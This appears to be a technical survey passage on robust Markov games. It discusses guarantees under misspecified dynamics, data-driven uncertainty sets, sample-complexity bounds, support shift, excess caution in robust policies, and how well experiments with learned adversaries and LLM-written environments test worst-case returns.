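A robust best response to ν protects player 1 from uncertain dynamics, but only while player 2 keeps playing ν. In the matching game with the set {K1, K2}, the robust best response to q = 0.7 is p = 0.3. As shown earlier, it has a robust value of 0.252 but a guaranteed level of only 0.06. The fair coin has a lower robust value, 0.22, but a higher guaranteed level, 0.1.

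Small changes by the opponent reduce the robust value less. If q rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the robust value of p = 0.3 drops to 0.188, still slightly better than the fair coin's 0.18. Near q = 0.7, the best response beats the coin as long as q stays between about 0.64 and 0.83. Player 1 should therefore use it only with good reason to think that q will stay in that range, which a strategic opponent has a reason to leave.

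### When the model is wrong but the truth is in the set

Now suppose player 1 wants protection from every opponent but trusts a single kernel. The optimal policy for K1 picks 1 with probability 1/6. The table shows what this policy and the fair coin guarantee against all opponents under each kernel.

| Policy | If K1 is true | If K2 is true |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for K1, p = 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/30 |
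| Fair coin, p = 1/2 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

By playing robustly, player 1 loses 1/6 − 1/10 = 1/15 if K1 is true and gains 1/10 − 1/30 = 1/15 if K2 is true.

A player who can put a probability on K1 may reasonably choose not to play the fair coin. If that probability is above one half, p = 1/6 has the highest average secured return of any policy. The fair coin suits a player who has no such probability, or who cares more about the lowest outcome than about the average.

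### When the truth lies outside the set

Suppose P* is not in U but is close to some kernel P in U, meaning that for every state and action pair, the two next-state distributions are within total-variation distance η. Fix both players' policies, and let V*(s) and V(s) be player 1's returns from state s under P* and P. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so both returns lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ). Let D be the largest difference between V* and V in any state.

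The two returns contain the same immediate reward, so their difference in state s comes entirely from the next state:

V*(s) − V(s) = γ × the average over action pairs of [ Σ P*(s′)(V*(s′) − V(s′)) + Σ (P*(s′) − P(s′)) V(s′) ].

The first sum averages differences that are at most D. The second measures what happens when probability η moves from one set of next states to another. No two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so this costs at most η/(1−γ). Therefore D ≤ γD + γη/(1−γ), and solving for D gives

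D ≤ γη/(1−γ)².

The true return is therefore at least the robust value minus γη/(1−γ)². This holds for every ν, so the guaranteed level also falls by at most the same amount.

With η = 0.01, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10 when γ = 0.9, but 99 out of a possible 100 when γ = 0.99, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee. This is discouraging for long games, because an error of one percentage point per transition is a good result for most simulators.

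The bound is looser than it needs to be, however. Lobel (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, proves a tight bound that grows more slowly than in proportion to η. One can see why by running the two games side by side with shared randomness. At each step they move to the same next state with probability at least 1−η, so after t steps they still agree with probability at least (1−η)^t. Until they part, the rewards are the same. The difference in return is therefore at most

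1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−η)).

For η = 0.01, this bound is 0.83 when γ = 0.9 and 49.7 when γ = 0.99. The improvement is large when γ = 0.99, but about half of the possible return could still be lost. No better bound of this kind is possible, because the difference equals the bound exactly when the model keeps play in a state with reward 1 forever but play actually leaves for a worthless state with probability η at each step.

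Most games are less fragile than that one. In the matching game, only the transition out of the starting state matters. If the model is wrong only about that transition, an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.09 when γ = 0.9. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) distinguishes two sources of loss that help explain the difference. A response error arises when the simulator predicts the wrong outcome in a given state. A state-displacement error arises when real play reaches different states from simulated play. Displacement can build up over a long game, but not in the matching game, where only one transition matters.

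The same paper bounds the loss from choosing a policy in an inaccurate simulator. If simulated and real returns differ by at most G for every policy, the real return of the policy that looks best in the simulator is at most 2G below that of the truly best policy. This is because the simulator may overrate the chosen policy by up to G and underrate the best one by up to G. The same argument applies to guaranteed levels in a zero-sum game, since each policy's guaranteed level also differs by at most G between the simulator and reality.

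Equilibria of games with partly shared interests lack this stability. Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty*, warn that a slight change in the environment can cause a catastrophic drop in the payoffs of an equilibrium learned in a simulator. They illustrate this with a game between a fisherman and law enforcement. This matters for the player-specific robust game, which is not zero-sum.

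Farhat and colleagues also claim that robust training helps outside the uncertainty set, because it produces policies that are less sensitive to disturbances in general. That may often be true in practice, but it does not always hold. Suppose that player 1 prepares for {K1, K2}, but in reality (1,1) leads to G with probability 1 and (2,2) with probability 0.1. The robust policy, a fair coin, then secures only 0.05, while the policy that is optimal for K1 alone secures 0.083.

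Player 1 can widen the uncertainty set and recompute the level that the same policy guarantees, instead of relying on a general bound. In the matching game with a nominal success probability of 0.6 for either kind of match and a total-variation radius σ of up to 0.6, the fair coin guarantees (0.6 − σ)/2, which is 0.3 at radius 0, 0.1 at radius 0.4 and 0 at radius 0.6. Plotting this level against the radius shows how quickly the guarantee falls as the set widens, which a single robust value does not show.

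### Sets built from data

So far the set was simply given. With enough data, the modeller can choose it so that it contains the true kernel with high probability. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use a standard result about observed frequencies. If a state and action pair has been tried n times in a game with S states, then with probability at least 1−δ the true next-state distribution differs from the observed frequencies by at most

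√( (2/n) ln((2^S − 2)/δ) )

in L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences and so twice the total-variation distance. For 10 states, 1,000 samples and δ = 0.05, the radius is √(0.002 × 9.93), or about 0.14. In total variation this is 0.07.

That radius covers only one combination of a state and an action pair. If each player has 3 actions, the game has 90 such combinations, and the guarantee needs all 90 distributions to lie in their sets at once. Dividing δ by 90 achieves this and raises the total-variation radius only to about 0.085, because δ appears inside a logarithm. Shrinking the radius tenfold, by contrast, takes a hundred times as many samples.

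These radii are large for a long game. With γ = 0.9, a total-variation radius of 0.07 can put the robust value as much as 3.9 out of 10 below the return in the estimated model. The matching game is easier because it has only two outcomes to estimate. If 60 of 100 observations of each kind of match are successes, the success probabilities are at least 0.45 with 95% confidence, and playing the fair coin secures about 0.23. With 10,000 observations of each kind and the same success rate, it secures 0.29, close to the 0.3 it would secure if both probabilities were exactly 0.6.

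The confidence applies to the process that produced the data. If the samples come from a simulator, the set contains the simulator's kernel with 95% probability, but the real kernel may be far from the simulator's. More simulated data makes the set smaller without making it more likely to contain the real kernel. The modeller has to add a second margin for the gap between simulator and reality, and can set its size only from real observations or engineering judgement.

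He and Parker learn from the true game and so avoid this problem. Their algorithm is "probably approximately correct" (PAC): with a chosen probability, its answer is within a chosen error ε. It keeps a confidence set for every state and action pair and steers play towards the pairs it has tried too rarely. For a game of H steps with rewards of size at most R, it stops when

½ R H² × (the largest L1 error) ≤ ε/4.

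The algorithm then searches for a pair of policies that is an approximate equilibrium under every kernel in the set. If it finds one, the pair is also an approximate equilibrium of the true game, because the true kernel is in the set. If it finds none, it reports that the true game has no exact equilibrium in memoryless policies. This report is reliable under the paper's assumptions, but the algorithm may also return an approximate equilibrium when the true game has no exact one.

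The stopping rule takes many samples to satisfy. With three steps, R = 1 and ε = 0.2, it requires an L1 error of at most 0.011 for every pair. In the experiments, a game with four states and four action pairs took about 5.9 million sampled plays. A coordination game took 43 million, or 730 million when the learner chose actions at random instead of steering towards rare pairs. The method also requires one learner to control both players during training, but an opponent in a real contest will not usually cooperate in the exploration. In addition, every relevant pair must be reachable, and the learner must know beforehand which transitions are possible.

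### How many samples a robust policy needs

Other results take the uncertainty radius σ as given and count how many samples from the nominal model a learner needs. The easiest setting is a generative model, a simulator that the learner can start from any state with any pair of actions. For total-variation sets, Shi and colleagues find an approximate robust equilibrium in this setting with a number of samples that grows with the product of the players' action counts. They also prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which has the same form but with the larger action count in place of the product.

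*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) removes the product, but only for coarse correlated equilibria. In such an equilibrium, a mediator recommends actions to all players, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore the recommendations. The result is useful when there are many players, but for two players the older bound is usually much smaller.

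Li and colleagues study learning from a fixed dataset. Their bound contains a coefficient C, which measures how poorly the data cover the situations that arise when one player follows a robust equilibrium policy and the other deviates. If a state and action pair never appears in the data, their algorithm starts with a reward of zero and equal probabilities for all next states. The table also includes Lu and colleagues' bound for learning by playing in the nominal model.

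The table gives the bounds for players with A and B actions, without constants and logarithms. D is the smaller of H and 1/σ. The last column uses S = 10, A = B = 3, H = 10, σ = 0.1 and an error of 1 out of a possible return of 10. In the last row, for He and Parker's setting, R = 1 and ρ is the smallest probability with which the learner can reach a relevant pair.

| Data | What the learner finds | Samples or plays | Example |
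|---|---|---|---|
| Generative model | Robust equilibrium | S·AB·H³·D/ε² | 900,000 |
| Generative model | Robust coarse correlated equilibrium | S·max(A,B)·H⁵·D⁴/ε⁴ | 30 billion |
| Fixed dataset | Robust equilibrium | at most C·S(A+B)·H⁵/ε² | 6 million × C |
| Play in the nominal model | Policies close to player 1's robust value on average | S²·AB·H²·D²/ε² | 9 million |
| Play in the true game | Approximate equilibrium of the true game, if one exists | S²·AB·H⁴/(ρε²) | 9 million / ρ |

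The numbers are only orders of magnitude, and the rows correspond to different goals, so the table is not a ranking. All the entries grow quickly with the horizon, and none would be practical for a game with millions of states.

D makes several of the bounds smaller when σ is larger, so a more cautious player needs less data. Lu and colleagues explain this through the spread of robust values. With radius σ, Nature can send play to the worst state with probability σ at every step, whatever state it would otherwise have reached. Good and bad states therefore soon lead to similar futures, and their robust values differ by at most

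(1 − (1−σ)^H)/σ,

which is less than 1/σ. For σ = 0.1 and H = 100, the best state is worth at most 10 more than the worst, although rewards could add up to 100. Small differences are easier to estimate. They also mean that the player is planning for a world in which good play has little lasting effect.

This saving depends on the shape of the set. According to Wang's survey of earlier work, total-variation sets never make a one-player problem harder to learn than the ordinary version, but sets based on the chi-square distance, which averages squared relative errors, can make it considerably harder.

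### States that never appear in training

A total-variation set lets Nature move probability to states that are impossible under the nominal model. If the learner can only play in the nominal model, it never reaches those states, so it cannot learn how to act in them. Lu and colleagues call this the curse of support shift, where the support is the set of next states with positive probability.

An example is a ten-step game in which player 2's actions have no effect. State x gives a reward of 1 per step and state y gives 0. In the simulator, play starts in x and stays there. State y has two exits, one that leads back to x and one that leaves play in y, and the learner does not know which is which. With a radius of 0.1, Nature moves play from x to y with probability 0.1 at each step. A learner who takes the exit back to x has a robust value of 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1, while one who takes the other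 exit has a robust value of about 6.5. The learner cannot find out which exit to take by playing in the simulator, because play there never leaves x.

A learner in this position has to guess, and a wrong guess adds to its loss in every episode. Lu and colleagues prove that in some one-player problems any learner's total loss grows in proportion to σHK, where K is the number of episodes. Farhat and colleagues prove a similar result for games, and so do Zheng and Lin (2025) in *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation*. A learner with a generative model avoids this difficulty because it can start the model in y and try both exits.

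The condition that some state has robust value zero also removes it. Zheng and Lin point out that adding a "fail state", with zero reward and no way out, satisfies this condition. They consider this realistic, since soldiers may die on any day and a player in a computer game may lose in any round. Adding the state does not change the best policy in the nominal model.

But it does change the robust problem. In the example above, Nature now prefers the fail state to y, because no policy can return from it. The robust value is 6.5 with either exit, so the learner has nothing left to find out. The learning theorem then applies, but the resulting policy may take the wrong exit if real play ever reaches y. The condition makes learning feasible by assuming that no policy could recover from the worst disturbance.

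Another option is to use an uncertainty set that excludes transitions to new states. Every kernel in a Kullback–Leibler ball allows only transitions that are possible under the nominal model, and He and Parker impose the same kind of limit directly. The worst case can then be learned from nominal play, but the guarantee no longer covers a real game that can reach a state the simulator never reaches.

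*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) changes the training instead, so that the learner samples whole plays from kernels inside the uncertainty set. The worst kernel is not known in advance, so the learner approximates it using pessimistic estimates of the robust values. In the example, some training episodes would then reach y and reveal the right exit. The method needs an environment whose dynamics the trainer can deliberately disturb, which is usually possible in a simulator but often impossible outside it.

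### A robust optimum can still be unsafe

Suppose the true dynamics are in the set, the set is correct, and player 1 has found the policy with the highest guaranteed level. In the matching game that level is 0.1, so the game may still end in the bad state with probability 0.9. At that probability, player 1 has a 35% chance of never reaching the good state in ten independent games. Even the best available policy could therefore be unacceptable. If B stands for a crash, the sensible decision is not to play, but solving the model cannot produce that decision unless the model includes it as an option.

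The guarantee concerns the expected return, which, as Grand-Clément notes, is only the average of a random discounted sum of rewards. A policy that always earns 5 has the same expected return as one that earns 0 or 10 with equal probability. Discounting can also make a late disaster have little effect on the return. With γ = 0.9, a crash after 50 steps that wipes out all later rewards lowers the return by at most 0.05 out of 10. Risk-averse models, which Grand-Clément treats separately, penalise bad outcomes directly. A modeller can also define the return as the probability of avoiding a crash, which makes the robust value a lower bound on that probability.

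The guarantee also assumes that the rewards capture what the modeller cares about. If the reward in a car race counts finishing first but ignores collisions, a robust policy may secure first place under every kernel in the set by ramming the other car. Enlarging the set of kernels does not fix this, because the reward still has no penalty for collisions. Zhang and colleagues allow rewards to be uncertain, but this helps only when the modeller knows which rewards might be wrong and by how much.

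An incomplete description of the state is less serious if the set is rectangular. Suppose tyre wear affects how the cars move but is not part of the state. The real game then has no single kernel on the modelled states, since the same state and actions lead to different distributions early and late in the race. The optimal robust policy keeps its guarantee as long as each of these distributions lies in the set for its state and action pair, because the proof allows Nature to choose the distribution based on the whole history. If worn tyres lead to a distribution outside the set, the loss bound applies.

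### Whether robust policies are too cautious

Critics of robust policies most often complain that they give up too much in likely conditions to guard against unlikely ones. Rectangular sets make this worse over long games. Suppose player 1 must pass ten points in a row, each with a nominal success probability of 0.99 that might be as low as 0.9. The nominal chance of passing all ten is 0.90. A rectangular set allows all ten points to be at their worst at once, which lowers the chance to 0.35. That combination is implausible if the ten risks have separate causes.

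One response is to limit which transitions Nature can combine. Grand-Clément's notes cover several uncertainty sets that do this, including "Lightning Does not Strike Twice", which limits how many transitions can depart from the nominal model. If at most two of the ten points can be at their worst, the chance of passing is 0.75. S-rectangular sets link Nature's choices only within each state, so they would not help here, where each point is a separate state.

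Linking Nature's choices does not always raise the guaranteed level against a free opponent. In the matching game, the level is 0.1 with both the s-rectangular set {K1, K2} and the larger rectangular set.

A smaller radius is the simplest remedy, but also the easiest to misuse. In the matching game with a nominal success probability of 0.6, halving the radius from 0.4 to 0.2 doubles the guaranteed level from 0.1 to 0.2. The optimal policy is to flip a fair coin in both cases, so player 1 is no safer, and the new guarantee is false if the true success probability of a match is below 0.4. Better data or a better simulator justifies a smaller radius, but a low robust value does not.

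Minimising regret instead of maximising the worst return is a larger change. It helps most when the set contains a kernel under which every policy does badly. For example, if we add to {K1, K2} a kernel under which every match fails, all policies have a guaranteed level of 0 and tie on worst-case return. The added kernel doesn't change any policy's worst-case regret, because no policy could have done better under it.

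Regret here means the value of the game under a kernel minus what the policy secures under that kernel. The fair coin has a regret of 1/15 under both K1 and K2, and every other policy has a higher regret under one of them. So with a free opponent, minimising regret selects the fair coin, which was also the safest policy before the hopeless kernel was added. Against the known opponent with q = 0.7, as the previous section showed, minimising regret and maximising the worst-case return recommend nearly opposite policies. A small regret does not guarantee a minimum return, so a player who must stay above a fixed level still needs the worst-case calculation.

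## Experiments with robust policies under changed dynamics

The guarantees above hold for correctly computed policies. A learned policy may not meet them, so researchers also train policies, change the dynamics and measure the resulting rewards.

In most of these experiments, the only adversary is the disturbance, such as a second learner that pushes a simulated robot or a generator that builds harder mazes. No player has aims of their own, so the experiments test robustness to Nature but do not show how the policy would do against an opponent who adapts to it. Zhou and Wei simulate two players under changed dynamics, as do Zheng and Lin, although the players in Zheng and Lin's game turn out to have no conflicting interests.

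### Two small games with exact worst cases

Zhou and Wei compare their learning algorithm with two variants. The non-robust variant omits the robust term. The other keeps it but omits the "exploiter" episodes, in which one player responds to the other's current policy so that the data also cover deviations. After training, they compute each policy's worst-case return in a family of perturbed environments.

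The robust values can be computed exactly in the two smallest games. Each setting has three runs of 1,500 episodes. In an attack-and-defence game, the robust version has a worst-case return of 0.660 and the non-robust version 0.822. In a game about guarding a queue, the non-robust version's return falls 51%, from 4.077 under the nominal model to 2.008 in the worst case, while the robust version's falls only 6%, from 1.154 to 1.080. But the robust version's worst-case return is still little more than half the non-robust version's. A small drop is therefore not evidence of safety, since it may only reflect a low nominal return.

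Caution alone cannot explain these results. Over any given set of kernels, the policy with the highest worst-case return does at least as well in the worst case as every non-robust policy. If a robust learner has a lower worst-case return than a non-robust one, either it has not found that policy or it was trained for a different set from the one tested. Both are possible here. The algorithm controls robustness through a weight β on the robust term, and Zhou and Wei give no radius for the shift, so their results do not show whether the test dynamics lay inside the set of kernels used in training.

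### Larger games with a strategic opponent

The main comparison uses linear-mixture games, whose nominal kernel combines d known components with unknown weights. For d = 8, training runs for 5,000 episodes on each of ten random seeds. The table shows means with 95% confidence intervals. The gap approximates how much the players could still gain by deviating.

| Version | Learner's own worst-case estimate | Exact worst-case return | Gap |
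|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.230 ± 0.088 | 0.230 ± 0.088 | 0.008 |
| Robust, β = 0.3 | 0.204 ± 0.069 | 0.239 ± 0.089 | 0.007 |
| Robust, β = 0.2 | 0.162 ± 0.057 | 0.236 ± 0.089 | 0.007 |
| Robust, β = 0.3, no exploiter | 0.254 ± 0.102 | 0.288 ± 0.115 | 0.064 |

The intervals for the exact returns overlap almost completely, partly because the games themselves differ from seed to seed. Comparing the versions on the same seeds removes that variation. With β = 0.3, the robust version earns 0.0094 (about 4%) more than the non-robust one, with an interval from 0.0007 to 0.0182. It does better on seven seeds, worse on two and the same on one, and three seeds account for more than four fifths of the gain. With β = 0.2, the difference is 0.0065 and the interval includes zero. Zhou and Wei added these paired tests after reviewers commented on the paper, and they describe the result as small-sample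 evidence.

There is no clear difference between the two versions in larger games either. With five seeds each, the robust version earns 0.053 and the other version 0.056 for d = 16, and for d = 32 they earn 0.076 and 0.069. The intervals are several times wider than these differences.

The learner's estimate ranks the three versions with small gaps in the wrong order. It puts the non-robust version first, although the exact computation puts it last, so someone who chose a policy by the estimate would have picked the least robust of the three.

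The version without exploiter episodes has the highest return, but its gap is about eight times as large, so its return may depend on an opponent who plays badly. Removing the slack in the robust version's consistency check has almost the same effect, with a return of 0.288 again and a gap of 0.062.

### A test that did not separate the methods, and its replacement

Zhou and Wei also study support shift, where the changed dynamics lead to states that training rarely or never reaches. They describe the size of the shift by an overlap level m. In their original test, with three seeds and 2,000 episodes per run, the robust version has a worst-case return of 0.4561 and the non-robust version 0.4562. They explain that the shift hardly distinguishes between the two learned policies.

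They then redesigned the test so that the shift harms an aggressive first action. The new results come from five seeds.

| Version | m = 0.05 | m = 0.08 | m = 0.10 | m = 0.12 | m = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.460 |
| Robust, β = 0.1 | 0.595 | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.592 | 0.591 |
| Robust, β = 0.2 | 0.584 | 0.594 | 0.574 | 0.592 | 0.591 |
| Robust, β = 0.3 | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.555 | 0.549 | 0.591 |
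| Robust, β = 0.2, no exploiter | 0.574 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The robust version with β = 0.1 outperforms the non-robust one at every level, by 0.03 to 0.13. At m = 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, the non-robust version mostly chooses the aggressive action in all five runs. The robust version with β = 0.1 mostly chooses the safe action in all five runs at every level except m = 0.10, where it does so in four.

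This is the clearest success in the study, but the test punishes aggression by design. It shows that the algorithm can learn caution when caution is rewarded, but not how often that is the case. Raising the weight on robustness from β = 0.1 to β = 0.3 worsens performance at four levels and makes no difference at the fifth. The exploiter episodes don't explain the gain either, because the version without them has the highest return at four levels.

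### A two-player game without a conflict

Zheng and Lin simulate a game with five states, three steps and two players whose rewards are not exact opposites. From the starting state, each player picks 0 or 1. If k is the sum of their choices, the next state is

- state 1 with probability 0.1k, which pays 1 per step to player 1 only
- state 2 with probability 0.1k, which pays 1 per step to player 2 only
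- a fail state with probability 0.1, which pays nothing
- a neutral state otherwise, which pays both players 0.45 per step.

In training, the game stays in its current state at the last step. In the test, states 1 and 2 instead lead to the fail state with probability ρ. This moves probability ρ from the current state to the fail state, so the test kernel is in the set of kernels used in training as long as ρ is at most the set's radius σ. The fail state already occurs in training, so there is no support shift.

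If the starting state pays nothing, each player's expected return is

0.81 + k(0.02 − 0.1ρ).

The formula is the same for both players because each player's action raises the chances of states 1 and 2 equally. Both players prefer k = 2 when ρ is below 0.2 and k = 0 when it is above. Their rewards conflict, but neither player can gain at the other's expense. In effect, a single decision maker faces an uncertain transition, so we learn little about strategic opponents from the test.

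The baseline is NQOVI, an algorithm for the same kind of game that ignores uncertainty in the dynamics. Zheng and Lin plot returns averaged over 100 seeds. As ρ grows, their robust algorithm achieves clearly higher returns than NQOVI. When they lower the reward in the neutral state, however, it achieves lower returns than NQOVI.

With a neutral reward of r, avoiding states 1 and 2 increases the return only if ρ exceeds 2 − 4r. This threshold is 0.2 for r = 0.45 but 0.8 for r = 0.3. When r = 0.3, a robust policy that always heads for the neutral state therefore loses return under every shift smaller than 0.8. At ρ = 0, for example, its return is 0.54, compared with 0.70 for the policy with k = 2.

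### Training against a learned disturbance

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against a second player that learned to apply disturbing forces to them. They then tested the robots with changed body mass and ground friction. These robots coped with the changes better than robots trained without an adversary. But applied forces are a different kind of disturbance from changes in mass and friction, so guarantees that require the true transition kernel to be in the uncertainty set used in training don't cover these tests.

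Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, report that researchers found adversarial training can be unstable even when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. A strong adversary also keeps forcing the robot into states from which it cannot recover, where it learns little. They also describe later methods that strengthen the adversary gradually, constrain the training process or add a measure of risk to the objective.

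Wu and colleagues change the adversary's reward to −(r + R(s)), where r is the robot's reward at each step and R(s) is positive when the robot is close to failing, for instance because its torso is too low. This gives the adversary an incentive to weaken its attacks when the robot is about to fall. In a walking and running task with five seeds, this adversary leads to higher returns and less variation during training than one that ignores risk. Strengthening the attacks in risky states instead severely destabilises training.

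Wu and colleagues' method also corrects a bias in the learner. The underlying algorithm keeps two estimates of each action's value and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating. Attacks widen the gap between the estimates. If they are 8 and 12, the algorithm uses 8, although their average is 10. The method adds a penalty on the squared difference between the estimates, scaled to their usual size. Wu and colleagues report better performance and robustness than strong earlier methods on a range of simulated control tasks.

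The new reward makes the adversary better for training the robot but worse for testing it. The two players' rewards now sum to −R(s), so the game is no longer zero-sum and the adversary no longer tries to minimize the robot's return. The robot's return against this adversary is therefore not a worst-case return, even if both have trained perfectly.

### Limits on what the disturbance may do

An adversary can also choose conditions under which every policy fails. As the previous section showed, such a kernel gives all policies the same worst-case return. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (Lanier, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method called FARR to address this problem. FARR counts an environment as feasible only if some policy could reach a benchmark return there, and it uses a variant of PSRO to train against the worst feasible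 environment.

FARR has been tested in a gridworld and three simulated control tasks. Its agents perform better in the worst feasible environments than agents trained on all environments, on random ones or to minimise regret. However, the benchmark now replaces the radius in determining which environments the guarantee covers, and a higher benchmark excludes more of them.

*Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) introduces GRAD, a method in which the adversary's perturbation can change only a little from one step to the next, as wind does. GRAD also uses PSRO, and in simulated control tasks it resists learned attacks better than earlier methods, both with and without this limit. An adversary without the limit can still use every sequence that obeys it, so the limit cannot lower a policy's worst-case return.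 It can raise the best achievable worst-case return, because the agent no longer has to prepare for sudden reversals.

### Environments written by a language model

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lets the adversary rewrite the whole environment, and the policy faces no other opponent. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main runs, writes both environments and policies as Python programs. The tasks are mazes with keys and locked doors, two-dimensional navigation between obstacles, and driving in the CARLA simulator.

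COvolve is a form of PSRO in which each payoff is a policy's success rate over 100 episodes. In each round the language model generates several new environments, and COvolve keeps the one that is hardest for the current equilibrium mixture of policies. Helper functions keep the environments solvable, which serves the same purpose as FARR's benchmark.

Sygkounas and colleagues first use the training environments to compare COvolve's mixture with the latest policy alone and with an equal mixture of all policies. The latest policy can no longer solve earlier environments, while COvolve's mixture largely keeps its performance. The researchers then test on standard environments not used in training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of success rates over two training seeds, with 100 test episodes each.

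| Test environment | Latest policy | Equal mixture | COvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with six rooms | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.86 ± 0.06 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Maze with a door and key | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.24 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Maze with a locked room | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.66 ± 0.16 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Driving in a new town | 0.62 ± 0.09 | 0.13 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.05 |

COvolve and the latest policy both succeed in every test maze, so the mazes do not distinguish them. The test mazes are also easier than the training mazes, with at most one locked door and one key. The best maze policy sees the whole map and plans a route with A*, a standard search algorithm, after every move, so a new layout only changes the planner's input. Doors, keys and movements work as they did in training. Sygkounas and colleagues take the perfect scores as evidence that the policies generalise, but the scores provide little evidence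 about robustness to errors in the dynamics.

The new town is a harder test because the car sees only its surroundings, and the roads have sharper turns, narrower lanes and more intersections. COvolve beats the latest policy by 0.09, but this is no more than the latest policy's standard deviation over only two seeds. The equal mixture probably does badly because it draws weak early policies as often as good later ones.

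COvolve's worst-case claim applies only to the environments on its list, and the success rates on those environments are estimates, each with a standard error of up to 0.05.

### Learned attackers and exact worst cases

In large games, researchers usually estimate the worst case by training an attacker against the finished policy π. Suppose the attacker ends with the opponent policy ν′ and the kernel P′. Then

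min J(π, ν, P) ≤ J(π, ν′, P′),

where the minimum runs over all opponent policies and all kernels in U. The attacker's result is an upper bound on the guaranteed level, so a failed attack provides no lower bound at all.

In the matching game with {K1, K2}, suppose player 1 picks 1 with probability 0.8. Player 1's return against each combination of an action and a kernel is:

| Player 2 picks | K1 | K2 |
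|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

An attacker that starts with action 1 and K2 and improves one choice at a time stays at a return of 0.16 for player 1, however long it trains. Switching to action 2 would raise the return to 0.2, and switching to K1 would raise it to 0.8. Gradually changing the probabilities of the actions and kernels does not help either, because every small step away from the starting combination also raises the return. The true guaranteed level is 0.04, which the attacker can reach only by changing both choices.

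An exact computation cannot miss the worst case in this way, because it compares all four combinations. In a larger game with a rectangular set, player 2's recursion for the shared-payoff game also finds the worst case. Zhou and Wei's small games are therefore stronger evidence than their size suggests, because they revealed robust policies with low worst cases that a weak attacker could have missed.

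Testing a policy on many random kernels does not establish its worst-case return, because an adversary would choose a low-return kernel even if random draws rarely produce it. If none of 300 independent draws gives a return below some level, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of drawing a kernel with a lower return is at most about 1%.

Comparing attackers can expose some weak ones. An attacker whose perturbations may change only slowly has fewer options than an unrestricted one, so if it does more damage, the unrestricted attacker has not found the worst case.

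When an exact computation over U is too hard, a rectangular set that contains U can still give a lower bound on the guaranteed level, because the minimum over a larger set is never higher. In the example, the smallest rectangular set containing K1 and K2 gives a lower bound of 0.04, and the attacker gives an upper bound of 0.16. The guaranteed level in this case is 0.04, equal to the lower bound.
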